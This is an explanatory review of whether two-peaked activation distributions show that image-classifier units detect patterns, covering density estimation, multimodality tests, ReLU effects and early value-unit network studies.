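# Neurons as pattern detectors in image classifiers: what bimodal activation distributions do and do not show

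## Units, activations and the inference from two peaks to a detected pattern

A convolutional neural network is a program that can learn from examples to label images. Engineers train it on a large set of photographs, each with a label such as "streetcar" or "lemon", until it labels most new photographs correctly. The network computes a label from an image's pixels through layers of simple arithmetic elements called hidden units, which many researchers call neurons. Training sets each unit's weights, and nobody decides in advance what the unit should respond to, so researchers have to find out afterwards what it stands for, if anything.

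A unit's activation distribution shows how often the unit outputs each value when many images are run through the network. Some of these distributions have two peaks, with most images at low values and a separate group at high ones. Under the presence-absence reading, the low group lacks some pattern, the high group has it, and the unit's output indicates which is the case. Inferring this from two peaks takes several steps, and each could fail while the others hold.

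### From pixels to feature maps

AlexNet, a classifier from 2012, is a convenient example because so many researchers have studied its units. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (Gale, Martin and colleagues, 2020) describes its input as a grid of 224 by 224 pixels. The first layer has 96 filters, each a grid of weights 11 pixels wide and 11 high. The network places a filter over one corner of the image, multiplies every pixel value under it by the corresponding weight, and adds up the products. The sum is high where the patch of image resembles the arrangement of the weights. The network repeats this calculation every four pixels across and down the image, which gives about 55 positions in each direction. One filter therefore turns one image into a grid of roughly 3,000 numbers, called a feature map.

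Later convolutional layers do the same to the feature maps below them. Each filter has a separate set of weights for each input map and adds the results into one new map. Some layers are followed by max pooling, which keeps only the highest value in each small neighbourhood and so shrinks the maps. AlexNet has five convolutional layers, the last with 256 filters, and then three fully connected layers. Units in the fully connected layers have no position in the image, and each gives a single number per image. The first two of these layers have 4,096 units each. The last has 1,000, one per label, and a softmax converts their values into probabilities.

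Between the weighted sum and the output stands an activation function, very often the rectified linear unit or ReLU. It leaves positive numbers as they are and replaces negative ones with zero:

ReLU(x) = max(0, x)

*Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024) gives a small worked example. Suppose three units in one layer output 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. A unit in the next layer with weights 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01 computes 0.068 − 0.008 + 0.606 = 0.666, which ReLU leaves unchanged. A neighbouring unit with weights −3.33, −4.50 and −0.92 computes −3.018, which ReLU changes to zero. The number before the activation function is the pre-activation, and the number after it is the activation. Pre-activations of −3.018 and −0.001 both produce an activation of zero, so recording only activations loses all differences between negative pre-activations.

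Feucht and Bau point out that researchers use the word "neuron" in different ways. Some mean a filter together with its whole feature map, while others call the map a "channel" and use "neuron" for a single position in it. The papers that Feucht and Bau discuss mostly follow the first usage, in which a unit, or neuron, is one channel of a convolutional layer or one element of a fully connected layer.

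### Recording one unit over a whole dataset

Most of the classifiers in this literature were trained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. The version from the 2012 competition has about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories, which are the classes the network learns to output. These classes leave out much of what the photographs contain. Very few identify people, for example, yet people appear in a great many of the images. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019), a study of the classifier InceptionV1, found activations in a middle layer that correspond to people and support classes such as "hammer", "flute", "bow tie" and "basketball". A hidden unit can therefore respond to a pattern for which the network has no label. The pattern might be an object, part of an object, a shape, a texture or a colour, so long as a person can name it.

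Recording a unit over a dataset means passing every image through the trained network, with the weights fixed, and storing the unit's output each time. Gale and colleagues did this with AlexNet and the full 1.3 million photographs. They kept the 721,536 that the network classified correctly, and analysed 233 units from the last convolutional layer and several thousand from the fully connected layers. For a fully connected unit, the record is one number per image. The researcher can plot these numbers as a histogram or as a kernel density estimate, which shows their distribution as a smooth curve.

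A convolutional unit produces a map of activations for each image, so plotting their distribution requires a rule for choosing which values to count. InceptionV1 evaluates each neuron hundreds of times per photograph, once for every overlapping patch. "Activation Atlas" used one million images and took the activations at one random position in each, avoiding the edges. Other options are to take the highest value in the map or the average. The choice changes what "present" means. If a photograph has one wheel in a corner, the highest value will probably come from the wheel, but a random position will usually fall on road or sky and give a low value. An activation distribution therefore depends on the unit, the set of images and the rule for choosing values, and published plots do not always make all three equally clear.

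### One unit, one pattern

Interest in single units comes from a hope that Elhage, Hume and colleagues describe in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022): in a perfect ImageNet classifier, every neuron would respond to one visual feature, such as the colour red, a left-facing curve or a dog snout, and stay silent whenever that feature was missing. If networks worked like this, a person could read a hidden layer as a list of the things in the picture. In the models they studied, Elhage and colleagues found some neurons that match features cleanly and others that do not.

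The idea is much older than these networks. In *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain*, Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues (1959) recorded from single fibres of a frog's optic nerve while they used a magnet to move small objects over the inside of an aluminium hemisphere in front of its eye. They looked for the stimulus that produced the strongest response in a fibre, then for the one aspect of it that mattered. The fibres fell into four main groups, none of which simply responded to the brightness of a point in the scene. One group responded to small dark objects with curved edges. Such a fibre stayed silent when the experimenters waved a colour photograph of flowers and grass in front of the eye. It responded strongly when they moved a fly-sized object across the photograph, but not when they fixed the object to the photograph and moved the two together. They were tempted to call these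 fibres "bug perceivers", in a passage reproduced on the web page *A system for detecting an accessible bug*.

Physiologists went on to find neurons with preferences of this kind throughout the visual system. In *Pattern Recognition and the Responses of Sensory Neurons*, Barlow (1969) used the term "trigger feature" for the pattern that sets a neuron off. He thought the hard part of recognition was avoiding responses to everything else that shares some of the right pattern's features.

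Neuroscientists still argue over whether any single neuron stands for a whole object or person. According to *The Value of Failure in Science*, Lettvin made fun of the idea in a 1969 lecture with a story about a surgeon who removes the brain cells that encode a patient's mother and then moves on to "grandmother cells". The term is still in use. *A theory of the brain* defends the view that single cells carry meaning on their own, and its evidence includes cells in the rabbit's retina that respond to edges of a particular orientation.

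Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, gave the standard definitions of local and distributed representations. A local (or localist) representation uses one computing element for each entity. In a distributed representation, each entity corresponds to a pattern of activity over many elements, and each element helps represent many entities. Hinton and colleagues thought that much of the local scheme's popularity came from its being easy to understand, since the hardware has the same structure as the knowledge it holds. In a distributed scheme, the value of one unit does not determine what is in the picture, much as one letter does not determine which word is on the page. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* also compares neurons to letters of the alphabet, on the grounds that networks rarely use neurons in isolation.

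AlexNet's output layer is local by construction, with one unit per class, so the dispute is about the hidden layers. Gale and colleagues use a strict test, calling a hidden unit localist for a class if every image of that class activates it more than any other image does. By their account, some researchers have reported grandmother cells in artificial networks, others have reported "object detectors" that fall short of that standard, and still others stress how distributed the learned representations are. These groups have also studied different networks and measured selectivity in different ways, so it is hard to say how much they disagree.

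Elhage and colleagues offer a reason why a network might not use one unit per pattern. They trained very small networks to store five artificial features in only two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network stored only the two most important ones, each in its own dimension. When each feature was absent 90 per cent of the time, the network stored all five, spread out like the corners of a pentagon. This arrangement causes interference, because activity in one feature looks like faint activity in others, but rare features are seldom active at the same time. They call storing more features than there are dimensions superposition. It would account for polysemantic units, which respond strongly to two or more unrelated patterns. They write that it is very unclear how much of this carries over from toy networks to real ones.

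### The steps in the inference

Researchers have also drawn conclusions from two-peaked plots outside image classification. *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (2017) describes a single unit in a text model whose values over a set of film reviews form one peak for positive reviews and another for negative ones. That unit alone classified the reviews with an error of 7.70 per cent, against 7.12 per cent for the model's full set of units. *Generating Sentiment-Preserving Fake Online Reviews Using Neural Language Models* (2019) turned this observation into a rule that a unit can count as a sentiment neuron if its outputs fall into two groups across several sentiment datasets. Although the 2017 unit separates the reviews well, its peaks correspond to two opposite qualities, praise and complaint, rather than to the presence and absence of one.

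The best-known example with images went in the other direction, from labelled images to histograms. *Building high-level features using large scale unsupervised learning* (2011) describes a network that learned from unlabelled images and contained a "face" neuron. The neuron's output tended to be above zero for faces and below zero for random other images. It separated the two with 81.7 per cent accuracy on a test set where always answering "no face" would score 64.8 per cent. But the researchers already knew which test images showed faces, and they drew the histograms from equal numbers of faces and non-faces. Someone who starts from an unlabelled curve can't separate or balance the two groups in this way.

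An invented case makes the steps visible. Suppose that somebody records a unit in a middle layer of an ImageNet classifier over 10,000 photographs and keeps the highest value in its feature map for each. Some 8,500 images form a hump around a value of 1, most of the rest form a second hump around 7, and few lie in between. The photographs with the highest values show bicycles, lorries, a pram and a tractor. The researcher writes "wheel detector" next to the unit's number. That label rests on four premises:

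1. The distribution has two modes, that is, two local peaks in its density.
2. Each mode holds one kind of input.
3. The two kinds differ by a pattern that a person can name.
4. The network uses that pattern in classifying.

The claim that a unit's activations have two modes concerns only the activation values, so a statistician could check it without looking at the images. The dip between the peaks might only reflect which 10,000 images the researcher happened to use, or how they smoothed the curve.

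Checking whether each hump contains only one kind of input requires looking at images from across the whole hump, including its tails. The upper hump could contain clock faces and dinner plates as well as wheels, and the lower hump could contain many wheels that the unit missed. The images with the highest activations would be the same bicycles and lorries whether or not the humps were mixed in this way.

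Even if the upper hump is uniform, its name can be wrong. Images of bicycles, lorries, prams and tractors share wheels, but they also share spokes or hubs, dark circles, and a hard surface underneath, and the unit could be responding to any of these. There may also be no good name. Elhage and colleagues decline to define a feature as something that humans understand, because a network might pick up a real regularity that nobody has a word for yet. The second and third premises are separate because a hump can hold a single kind of input that no one can describe.

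Activations alone cannot show whether the network uses the pattern. Later layers might give the unit's output almost no weight, or might get the same information from many other units. The usual way to find out is to change the unit's value and observe the effect on the network's output. In one such test, researchers could make a model write positive or negative reviews by fixing the value of its sentiment unit at +1 or −1.

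People also reason in the opposite direction, usually without saying so, and assume that if a unit detects a pattern, its activation distribution must have two modes. Anyone who accepts this will conclude that a unit with a single peak is not a detector. The reasoning is that a detector works like a switch, off for most images and on for a few, so its activations should form two peaks.

In 1969 Barlow asked whether a sensory neuron signals the degree of certainty that its trigger feature is present, rather than only the feature's presence, as in the switch picture. He treated the neuron's response as a kind of statistical test of the hypothesis that the feature is absent. The less probable the incoming signals would be under that hypothesis, the stronger the response. Cells in the cat's retina behaved roughly like this when he and a colleague changed the brightness of a spot of light, though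 the cells' firing levelled off at about 100 impulses per second. By 1972 the idea was the last of five "dogmas" (reprinted in Information Philosopher's *Horace Barlow*), which states that a high rate of firing corresponds to high certainty that the trigger feature is present.

Artificial units have a similar property by construction. Elhage and colleagues note that a unit that compares its input with a template of weights fires more strongly the better the match. Photographs contain wheels that are edge-on, half-hidden or blurred, as well as things that are nearly wheels, and such a unit could give each of them a different value. Whether those values would still form two peaks depends on the unit's weights and on how often each degree of match occurs in the images.

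## How an activation distribution is estimated and its peaks are counted

A researcher cannot observe the density of a unit's activations directly, only a list of activation values. Turning that list into a curve or a test result involves several choices that can add or remove a peak, and hidden units bring their own complications.

### Three ways to draw the same numbers

Suppose a unit's activations for six images are 1, 2, 3, 6, 7 and 8. A histogram divides the range into bins and counts the values in each. Bins of width 2, starting at zero, hold 1, 2, 0, 2 and 1 values, which makes two peaks. Bins of width 5, with edges at −3, 2, 7 and 12, hold 1, 3 and 2 values, which makes one. The number of peaks can therefore depend on the choice of bins. Larger samples reduce this problem but don't remove it. In *Analyzing the fine structure of distributions*, Thrun, Gehlert and Ultsch (2020) drew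 1,000 values from a uniform distribution, which has a flat density, and a histogram with the software's default bins still suggested several peaks.

Histograms take up little space because counts from different images can be added together. In *Visual DNA*, Ramtoula, Gadd and colleagues (2023) kept a 1,000-bin histogram for every neuron of a vision network. They calculated that the histograms for a collection of 70,000 photographs need about 80 megabytes, while the full record of activations would need 1.1 terabytes.

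A jittered density plot draws one dot for each input instead of grouping inputs into bins. The unit's activation sets the dot's horizontal position, and a random number sets its vertical position so that inputs with equal activations don't hide one another. Berkeley and colleagues used these plots for hidden units in 1995. Dawson and Medler (1996) plotted 8,124 inputs this way in *Of Mushrooms and Machine Learning*, and Gunay (2000), in *Observing Hidden Unit Activations*, shows a jittered density plot next to a histogram of the same unit. Because each input has its own dot, a group of 100 among 10,000 appears as a thin scatter, whereas a histogram might give it a bar too low to see. With a million images, however, the dots merge into a solid block.

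A kernel density estimate (KDE) puts a small bump on each value and averages the bumps. With Gaussian bumps, the height of the curve at a point x is

f(x) = 1 / (n h √(2π)) × Σ exp(−(x − Xᵢ)² / (2h²))

where X₁ to Xₙ are the recorded values and h, the bandwidth, is the standard deviation of each bump.

For the six activations and a bandwidth of 1, the factor in front of the sum is 0.0665. At x = 2, the activation of 2 adds 1 to the sum, its neighbours 1 and 3 add 0.607 each, and the three high values add almost nothing. The height is 0.0665 × 2.213 = 0.147, and by symmetry it is the same at x = 7. At x = 4.5, halfway between the groups, the sum is only 0.742 and the height is 0.049. The curve therefore has two peaks and a valley a third as high. With a bandwidth of 3, the height is 0.082 at x = 2 and 0.093 at x = 4.5, so the curve has a single peak there. The two peaks merge into one at a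 bandwidth of about 2.34. With a bandwidth of 0.3, the curve has six peaks, one over each value.

Most software sets the bandwidth by a rule. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *critband*, use a common one:

h = 1.06 × min(s, IQR / 1.34) × n^(−1/5)

Here s is the standard deviation and IQR is the interquartile range, the width of the interval that holds the middle half of the data. Other authors use 0.9 in place of 1.06. For the six activations, 1.06 gives a bandwidth of 2.13 and a valley only 2 per cent lower than the peaks, while 0.9 gives 1.81 and a valley 12 per cent lower. The constant 1.06 suits data from a single Gaussian, so the rule tends to smooth too much when there are two groups. Scott's rule, which Thrun and colleagues name as the default in the Python plotting package seaborn, also shrinks the bandwidth in proportion to n^(−1/5), so a hundred times as many images make the bumps only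 about two and a half times narrower. Plug-in rules do not assume a single Gaussian and instead estimate from the data how sharply the density bends.

The choice of rule can greatly change the number of peaks. Ameijeiras-Alonso, Crujeiras and Rodríguez-Casal (2016), in *Mode testing, critical bandwidth and excess mass*, applied two rules to a standard test case, the thickness of 485 Mexican stamps from 1872. The rule of thumb gave a bandwidth of 0.0039 and a plug-in rule gave 0.0012. Judging from their other figures, the first curve has at most four peaks and the second has more than seven.

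### Two kinds of image can share one peak

The number of peaks in a distribution can differ from the number of groups in it, even when the density is known exactly. *Is Human Height Bimodal?* (Schilling, Watkins and Watkins, 2002) examines survey data on the heights of Americans in their twenties. The men averaged 69.3 inches and the women 64.1, with standard deviations of just under 3 inches. If each group follows a Gaussian, the combined density has one peak, although statistics textbooks often use the heights of men and women as an example of a distribution with two. The means would have to be about 6.1 inches apart to produce two peaks.

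An equal mixture of two Gaussians with the same standard deviation σ has two modes if and only if the means are more than 2σ apart. Schilling and colleagues give a short proof. A Gaussian curve bends downwards within one standard deviation of its mean and upwards beyond that. If the means are more than 2σ apart, the point halfway between them is more than σ from each, so both curves bend upwards there and their sum has a valley. If the means are closer than that, both curves bend downwards at the halfway point and the sum has a peak there. The valley is barely visible just beyond 2σ and reaches a depth of 36 per cent at about 3σ. The means must be further apart if the groups are unequal. For example, if one group makes up 30 per cent of the total, the second mode appears only at 2.72σ.

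Small samples can also show two peaks when the underlying density has only one. In a 1914 photograph, 175 students stand in columns by height, and the columns form two peaks, even though all the students were men. Schilling and colleagues also cite a 1964 test with twelve histograms, each of 50 random values from a single Gaussian. About eight of the histograms were irregular enough to pass for bimodal.

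For hidden units, the share of each group matters even more, because most patterns are rare in a large collection of photographs. Suppose that images without a pattern give activations that follow N(0, 1), a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that images with the pattern follow N(4, 1). If a share p of the images has the pattern, the density is

f(x) = (1 − p) φ(x) + p φ(x − 4)

where φ is the density of N(0, 1). At equal shares the means are four standard deviations apart, so there are two modes, with a valley 27 per cent as high as the peaks.

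At other shares, a second mode requires the curve to rise somewhere between 0 and 4. Working out the slope and rearranging gives the condition

((4 − x) / x) × exp(4x − 8) > (1 − p) / p

The left side has a maximum of about 73.3, at x = 2 + √3 (about 3.73). The second mode therefore exists only if there are fewer than 73.3 images without the pattern for every image with it, which means p must be above about 1.35 per cent. In a set of 10,000 images, the minimum is 135 images with the pattern.

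Suppose someone uses the unit as a detector and counts every image with an activation above 3 as having the pattern. This threshold is one standard deviation below the mean activation of the pattern images, so it catches 84 per cent of them, however many there are. It is three standard deviations above the mean activation of the other images, so 0.13 per cent of those exceed it.

| Images with the pattern, out of 10,000 | Modes | Recall | Precision |
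|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 2 | 84% | 99.8% |
| 1,000 | 2 | 84% | 98.6% |
| 200 | 2 | 84% | 93% |
| 100 | 1 | 84% | 86% |
| 10 | 1 | 84% | 38% |

With 100 pattern images, the threshold catches about 84 of them along with about 13 of the 9,900 others, which gives a precision of 86 per cent. The unit separates the two kinds of image equally well in every row. When the number of pattern images drops from 200 to 100, the second peak disappears, but precision falls by only seven percentage points. Even at 200, the second peak would be invisible on an ordinary plot, because it is about a fiftieth as high as the first and the valley before it is 3 per cent deep. A single peak is therefore weak evidence that a unit does not detect a rare pattern. The histograms of the 2011 "face" neuron used equal numbers of faces and other images, so they correspond to the top row, where a second peak is easiest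 to get.

### Tests for more than one mode

The number of peaks in a curve depends on its bandwidth, so statisticians have looked for tests that don't require choosing a bandwidth. Silverman proposed such a test in 1981. With Gaussian bumps, widening the bandwidth never adds a peak, so the curve has a single peak at every bandwidth above some threshold. This threshold is called the critical bandwidth, and it is 2.34 for the six activations. A large critical bandwidth is strong evidence for two modes, because it means the peaks merge only after a lot of smoothing.

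To judge whether the critical bandwidth is unusually large for data from a one-peaked distribution, the researcher treats the one-peaked curve at that bandwidth as the true density. They draw many samples of the original size from it, rescaled to match the spread of the data, and find the critical bandwidth of each. The p-value is the share of these samples whose critical bandwidth is at least as large as that of the original data. The same procedure can test for two modes against more than two, and so on. *Macros to Conduct Tests of Multimodality in SAS* (2018) describes how to estimate the number of modes by starting at one and stopping at the first number that the test does not reject.

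Outliers can distort this test. Ameijeiras-Alonso and colleagues cite Hall and York's result that, when the data have no known limits, the critical bandwidth for one mode generally depends on the extreme values in the sample rather than on the modes. A single outlier forms its own bump, which only a very wide bandwidth can absorb. *Filtered Batch Normalization* (2020) reports activations 140 standard deviations from the mean in the fully connected layers of VGG, a widely used image classifier. Hall and York's version of the test looks for modes only within a stated interval, and the R package described in *Multimode* (2018) uses this version when the researcher supplies the limits.

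Silverman's test can also miss a real second mode. Zhang and Wang include two mixtures that they call "barely separated" and "near unimodal". Each has two equally weighted components and 600 values. In one, the means are 1 apart and the standard deviations are 0.4. In the other, the means are 1.5 apart and the standard deviations are 0.6. Both separations equal 2.5 standard deviations, so the two densities have the same shape and, by the rule above, two modes. The test gave p-values of 0.251 and 0.055, so it did not reject a single mode at the usual 5 per cent level in either case. The p-values differ because of chance in the sampling.

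The dip test, which Hartigan and Hartigan introduced in 1985, needs no bandwidth at all. It starts from the function Fₙ(x), the share of recorded values that are at or below x, and compares it with the same function for every possible distribution with one mode. The dip is the largest vertical gap between Fₙ and the one-mode distribution that fits it best:

D = min over one-mode F of ( max over x of |Fₙ(x) − F(x)| )

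The researcher then checks how often samples from a uniform distribution have a dip at least as large. This comparison is demanding because samples from a flat density easily show dips by chance. Ameijeiras-Alonso and colleagues ran the test on samples of 1,000 from densities with one mode. At the 10 per cent level, it wrongly found more than one mode in fewer than one sample in 500, whereas a well-calibrated test would do so in about one in ten. Silverman's test was also very cautious in most cases. A significant dip test is therefore good evidence for more than one mode, but a non-significant result is only weak evidence that there is just one.

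Freeman and Dale (2012), in *Assessing bimodality to detect the presence of a dual cognitive process*, measured how far apart two Gaussian groups must be before the dip test detects them. In samples of 2,000, equal groups had to be about three standard deviations apart. The required distance rose to four when the smaller group made up 25 per cent of the sample, five at 10 per cent, and about seven at 5 per cent. The unit in the table, with groups four standard deviations apart, has two modes when 5 or 10 per cent of images contain the pattern, but the dip test would usually miss the second in a sample of 2,000. Freeman and Dale counted every mixture as bimodal, even with groups only one standard deviation apart, so some of the results they counted as misses were correct about the number of modes. With larger samples, the test can detect groups that are closer together. Thrun and colleagues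 found that with 31,000 values in two equal groups, the test usually became significant at a separation of about 2.4 standard deviations.

A third measure, the bimodality coefficient, needs only the sample size and two summary statistics. Pfister, Schwarz and colleagues (2013), in *Good things peak in pairs*, give the formula as

BC = (m₃² + 1) / (m₄ + 3(n − 1)² / ((n − 2)(n − 3)))

where m₃ is the skewness, a measure of lopsidedness, and m₄ is the excess kurtosis, which is high when a distribution has heavy tails. A uniform distribution has a coefficient of 5/9, or about 0.555, and users take higher values as a sign of two modes. The example with equal shares of N(0, 1) and N(4, 1) scores 0.58. But lopsidedness alone can push the coefficient over the line. Pfister and colleagues show a skewed set of 100 values with one obvious peak that scores higher than a similar set with two. They also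 point out that nobody can derive the coefficient's probability distribution, so it doesn't allow a proper significance test. In Freeman and Dale's simulations, it wrongly flagged samples from a single group in either 14 or 21 per cent of cases, since the paper gives both figures.

Some researchers instead fit one Gaussian and then two, and check whether the two-Gaussian model fits enough better to justify its extra parameters. This counts Gaussian components rather than modes, and a single skewed peak can easily need two components. Freeman and Dale's version of this method selected two components for 81 per cent of the samples drawn from a single group.

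### What ReLU does to the curve

All these methods work best on smooth data, but a ReLU unit turns every negative pre-activation into exactly zero, so its output distribution has a spike at zero and a spread of positive values. The spike is often large. According to *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon* (2022), about half of a ReLU layer's outputs are typically zero before training, and far more are zero after it. *Compressing DMA Engine* (2017) reports that zeros averaged 62 per cent over whole networks during training, with a maximum of 93 per cent, for classifiers including AlexNet, VGG and GoogLeNet (another name for InceptionV1). *Speeding up Convolutional Neural Networks By Exploiting the Sparsity of Rectifier Units* (2017) reports 50 to 95 per cent. These figures pool many units, and the share for a single unit can be higher or lower.

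A KDE turns the spike at zero into a bump that looks like a group of similar images. Suppose a unit's pre-activations follow N(1, 1). ReLU sets the 16 per cent that are negative to zero. For 2,000 images, the rule of thumb gives a bandwidth of about 0.2, and the KDE has a peak of height 0.48 just above zero, a valley of 0.36 at 0.5 and a second peak of 0.39 at 1. A reader might take the first peak for "pattern absent" and the second for "pattern present", although the values before ReLU have only one peak. A narrower bandwidth makes the false peak taller because it concentrates the same 16 per cent of values in a narrower bump.

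About a tenth of the area under this curve also lies below zero, though a ReLU unit never outputs a negative value. Thrun and colleagues found the same problem in a standard density plot of tax data that they had clipped to between 1,800 and 6,000. The curve extended past both limits and was too low just inside them.

The spike also causes problems for the tests. Given enough data, a dip test will reject a single mode for the unit just described, because its distribution has a spike at zero and rises again towards 1. That result is correct for the activations, but it reflects only the clipping. The bimodality coefficient does worse. It is 0.68 for ReLU activations whose pre-activations follow N(0, 1), higher than the 0.58 for the genuine equal mixture. The bandwidth rule fails when more than three quarters of the values are zero, because the interquartile range, and therefore the bandwidth,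 is then zero.

The simplest remedy is to record pre-activations, which have no spike. If only activations are available, the researcher can report the share of exact zeros and draw the curve for the positive values alone, with an estimator that stops at zero. Thrun and colleagues switch to jittered points when the data contain few distinct values. Other activation functions also affect the distribution. The sigmoid, common in older networks, maps pre-activations to values between 0 and 1, so strongly negative inputs end up near 0 and strongly positive ones near 1. *Deep Neural Networks as Complex Networks* (2022) found activations concentrated at those two values in networks trained on handwritten digits.

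A logarithmic vertical axis stretches the low parts of a density curve without adding or removing peaks. In the example with 100 pattern images among 10,000, it would show a clear shoulder near 4, where the density is about thirty times higher than it would be without those images. Taking logarithms of the activations, however, changes the density itself and can create peaks. Suppose that half of a unit's positive activations follow an exponential distribution with mean 1 and the other half one with mean 100. On the ordinary scale, the density falls steadily from zero and has no second peak, but the density of the logarithms has two equally clear peaks, at activations of about 1 and 100. Exact zeros have no logarithm, so they disappear from such a plot unless the researcher first adds a small constant, and the position of their peak then depends on that constant.

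### From a feature map to one number

The rule that reduces a convolutional unit's feature map to one value can matter as much as the bandwidth. Suppose a unit's map has 14 by 14 positions (196 in all), and half of the photographs contain a wheel that affects one position. Pre-activations are independent and follow N(4, 1) at wheel positions and N(0, 1) everywhere else. At any single position, the unit distinguishes wheel from background as well as the detector in the table did.

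If the researcher records one random position per photograph, that position falls on a wheel in one of every 392 photographs, or 0.26 per cent of the recorded values. This is well below the 1.35 per cent needed for a second mode. Pooling all positions, as Ramtoula and colleagues do, leaves the share unchanged. Averaging each map also produces only one peak, because a wheel raises the average by 4/196, or about 0.02, while the averages of wheel-free maps have a standard deviation of 0.07. The means for maps with and without a wheel are therefore only 0.3 standard deviations apart.

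Taking the highest value in the map preserves the wheel's signal but also raises the background, because the highest of 196 random values is usually large. For photographs without a wheel, the typical maximum is 2.7, and 23 per cent of the maxima exceed the threshold of 3, compared with 0.13 per cent of values at a single position. The maxima of wheel photographs centre on about 4. The two groups of maxima together still form a single peak, now with a broad shoulder on its right. If wheel positions followed N(6, 1) instead, the maxima would form two peaks and the averages would still form one. Neighbouring positions in a real map respond to overlapping patches of the image, so their values are not independent and the background maximum would rise less than in this example.

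### What a report of two peaks should state

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) shows activation distributions for 15 randomly chosen GoogLeNet units, with each unit's activations divided by its largest absolute activation. In the caption, the researchers call the distribution unimodal and treat this as apparent from the plot. Choosing the units at random was sensible because hand-picked units would provide little evidence about the others. Dividing by the largest value does not change the number of peaks, but one extreme activation would compress the rest into a narrow range around zero. Someone judging by eye would also miss a second group as small as 100 images in 10,000.

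A researcher who reports two peaks should state which images were used, how many there were and, if anyone has counted, how common the pattern is among them. Readers also need to know whether the values come from before or after the activation function, what share is exactly zero if they come after a ReLU, and, for a convolutional unit, how each feature map was reduced to one number. A KDE should be reported with its bandwidth and preferably the range of bandwidths over which both peaks survive. A test should be reported with its name, the number of modes under the hypothesis and the p-value. For the invented wheel unit with humps near 1 and 7, all of this could fit in one sentence: "We took the highest pre-activation in each feature map for 10,000 ImageNet photographs and estimated the distribution with a Gaussian KDE of bandwidth 0.5, which has two peaks at every bandwidth from 0.4 to 1.5,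 and a dip test against one mode gives p < 0.01."

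## Activation distributions that have been measured, from small networks to ImageNet classifiers

Whether a hidden unit's activation distribution has two peaks depends heavily on the network's design. The clearest separate peaks come from small networks with unusual activation functions and simple binary inputs, while units randomly sampled from GoogLeNet, an ordinary ImageNet classifier, each had one peak. In some other image classifiers, nearly every unit in a layer has two peaks because the designers chose an activation function that produces them.

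### Bands in a network for logic problems

Berkeley, Dawson and colleagues described several separate peaks in each unit's activations in *Density Plots of Hidden Value Unit Activations Reveal Interpretable Bands* (1995). They trained a network on short arguments such as "If A then B; A; therefore B", for which it had to output the type of argument and whether the argument was valid. The 576 arguments, each coded as 14 binary digits, used four letters, with or without negation, and three connectives: "or", "if ... then" and "not both ... and". The network's ten hidden units were value units, which have a Gaussian activation function, so a unit's output was highest when its weighted sum was close to one value and fell towards zero on both sides.

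After training the network, the researchers drew a jittered density plot of each hidden unit's activations for all 576 arguments (Berkeley, 1997, *What the #$∗%! is a Subsymbol?*). The dots often formed separate bands. For each band, they looked for "definite features". A definite feature is either an input digit with the same value for every argument in the band, or a pair of digits that are always equal or always opposite.

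Hidden unit 8 had three bands of 192 arguments each. Mean activation was 0.03 for arguments with "or", 0.11 for those with "if ... then", and 0.82 for those with "not both ... and". Berkeley calls the unit a connective detector. A kernel density estimate would probably have merged the two lower bands into one peak, because the rule of thumb gives a bandwidth of about 0.11 for these values. Someone reading that curve would correctly link the upper peak to "not both ... and" but would miss that the unit also separates "or" from "if ... then".

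Berkeley adds that unit 8 was not typical. In hidden unit 3, 456 arguments had activations close to zero and no definite features. In another 86, with activations around 0.99, the first letter of the first premise was the letter in the conclusion, and the second letter of the first premise was the letter in the second premise. A band of 12 arguments around 0.81 had both of these features and several others, including the connective "or". Bands without definite features were common near zero, and Berkeley and colleagues concluded that they held all the inputs to which the unit's other bands were not sensitive. The presence-absence reading predicts roughly this for the lower mode, where the inputs need have nothing in common except that they lack the pattern.

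The researchers could interpret almost all the bands in this way. They also found that every valid argument of the form "If A then B; A; therefore B" fell into the same combination of bands across the ten units. Together, the features of those bands nearly matched the textbook rule for such arguments.

Dawson and Medler found bands in a network that classified mushrooms as edible or not from lists of properties such as odour and gill size. One of its four hidden units had two bands in which every mushroom smelled foul, a good sign of poison. Another unit had bands that are much harder to name. The description of one lists more than a dozen properties, some of them conditional, such as an odour of almond or anise if the mushroom has bruises. Another band of this unit mixed poisonous mushrooms that smelled foul or musty with edible ones that smelled of almond or anise. The second premise can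 therefore hold, in the sense that the members of a band share many properties, while the third fails because nobody would recognise the combination as one pattern.

### The objection from coarse coding

Berkeley took the logic network as evidence that hidden units can work somewhat like symbols, since a single activation of unit 8 denotes a particular connective. Piercey and Dawson (1999), in *Coarse Coding in Value Unit Networks*, replied that this conclusion was premature. They wrote that single bands did not stand for anything so simple in most of the other value-unit networks that researchers had interpreted.

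One example is a network with six hidden units that answers questions about family trees. The input is a person and a relationship, such as "James, father", and the correct output is the name of James's father. There were 312 questions, 52 about each of six families with the same structure. All six hidden units had clear bands, some with obvious meanings. One unit had six bands of 52 questions, one for each family. Another put all 156 questions with a male answer into a single band.

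For most bands, however, the best description is a list of alternatives. Take the question "Who is Victoria's father?" and leave aside the two units that identify the family. The question falls into one band in each of the other four units:

- a band of 156 questions, none of which asks for an aunt or uncle
- a band of 12 questions that ask for either parent of a woman in Victoria's position
- a band of 36 questions that ask for the husband or wife of one person, or the father or mother of another
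- the band of 156 questions with a male answer

Only one position in the family tree fits all four bands. Changing the question to ask for Victoria's mother changes only the last band. This is coarse coding, in which each unit responds to a broad range of inputs and the network identifies an individual from the overlap between several units. Piercey and Dawson argue that this applies even to the two units that identify the family. If one of these were removed, they say, the other could not produce the right family name by itself, even though one of its bands contains only questions about that family.

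The objection is to the step from a band's description to what the unit does in the network, not to the bands themselves, so it leaves the first premise intact. Dawson and Piercey later supported the objection with lesioning studies, in which they damaged parts of trained networks and observed the effect. A replication then traced their results to their choice of threshold function, since the significant effects disappeared with a threshold closer to the one in the original studies.

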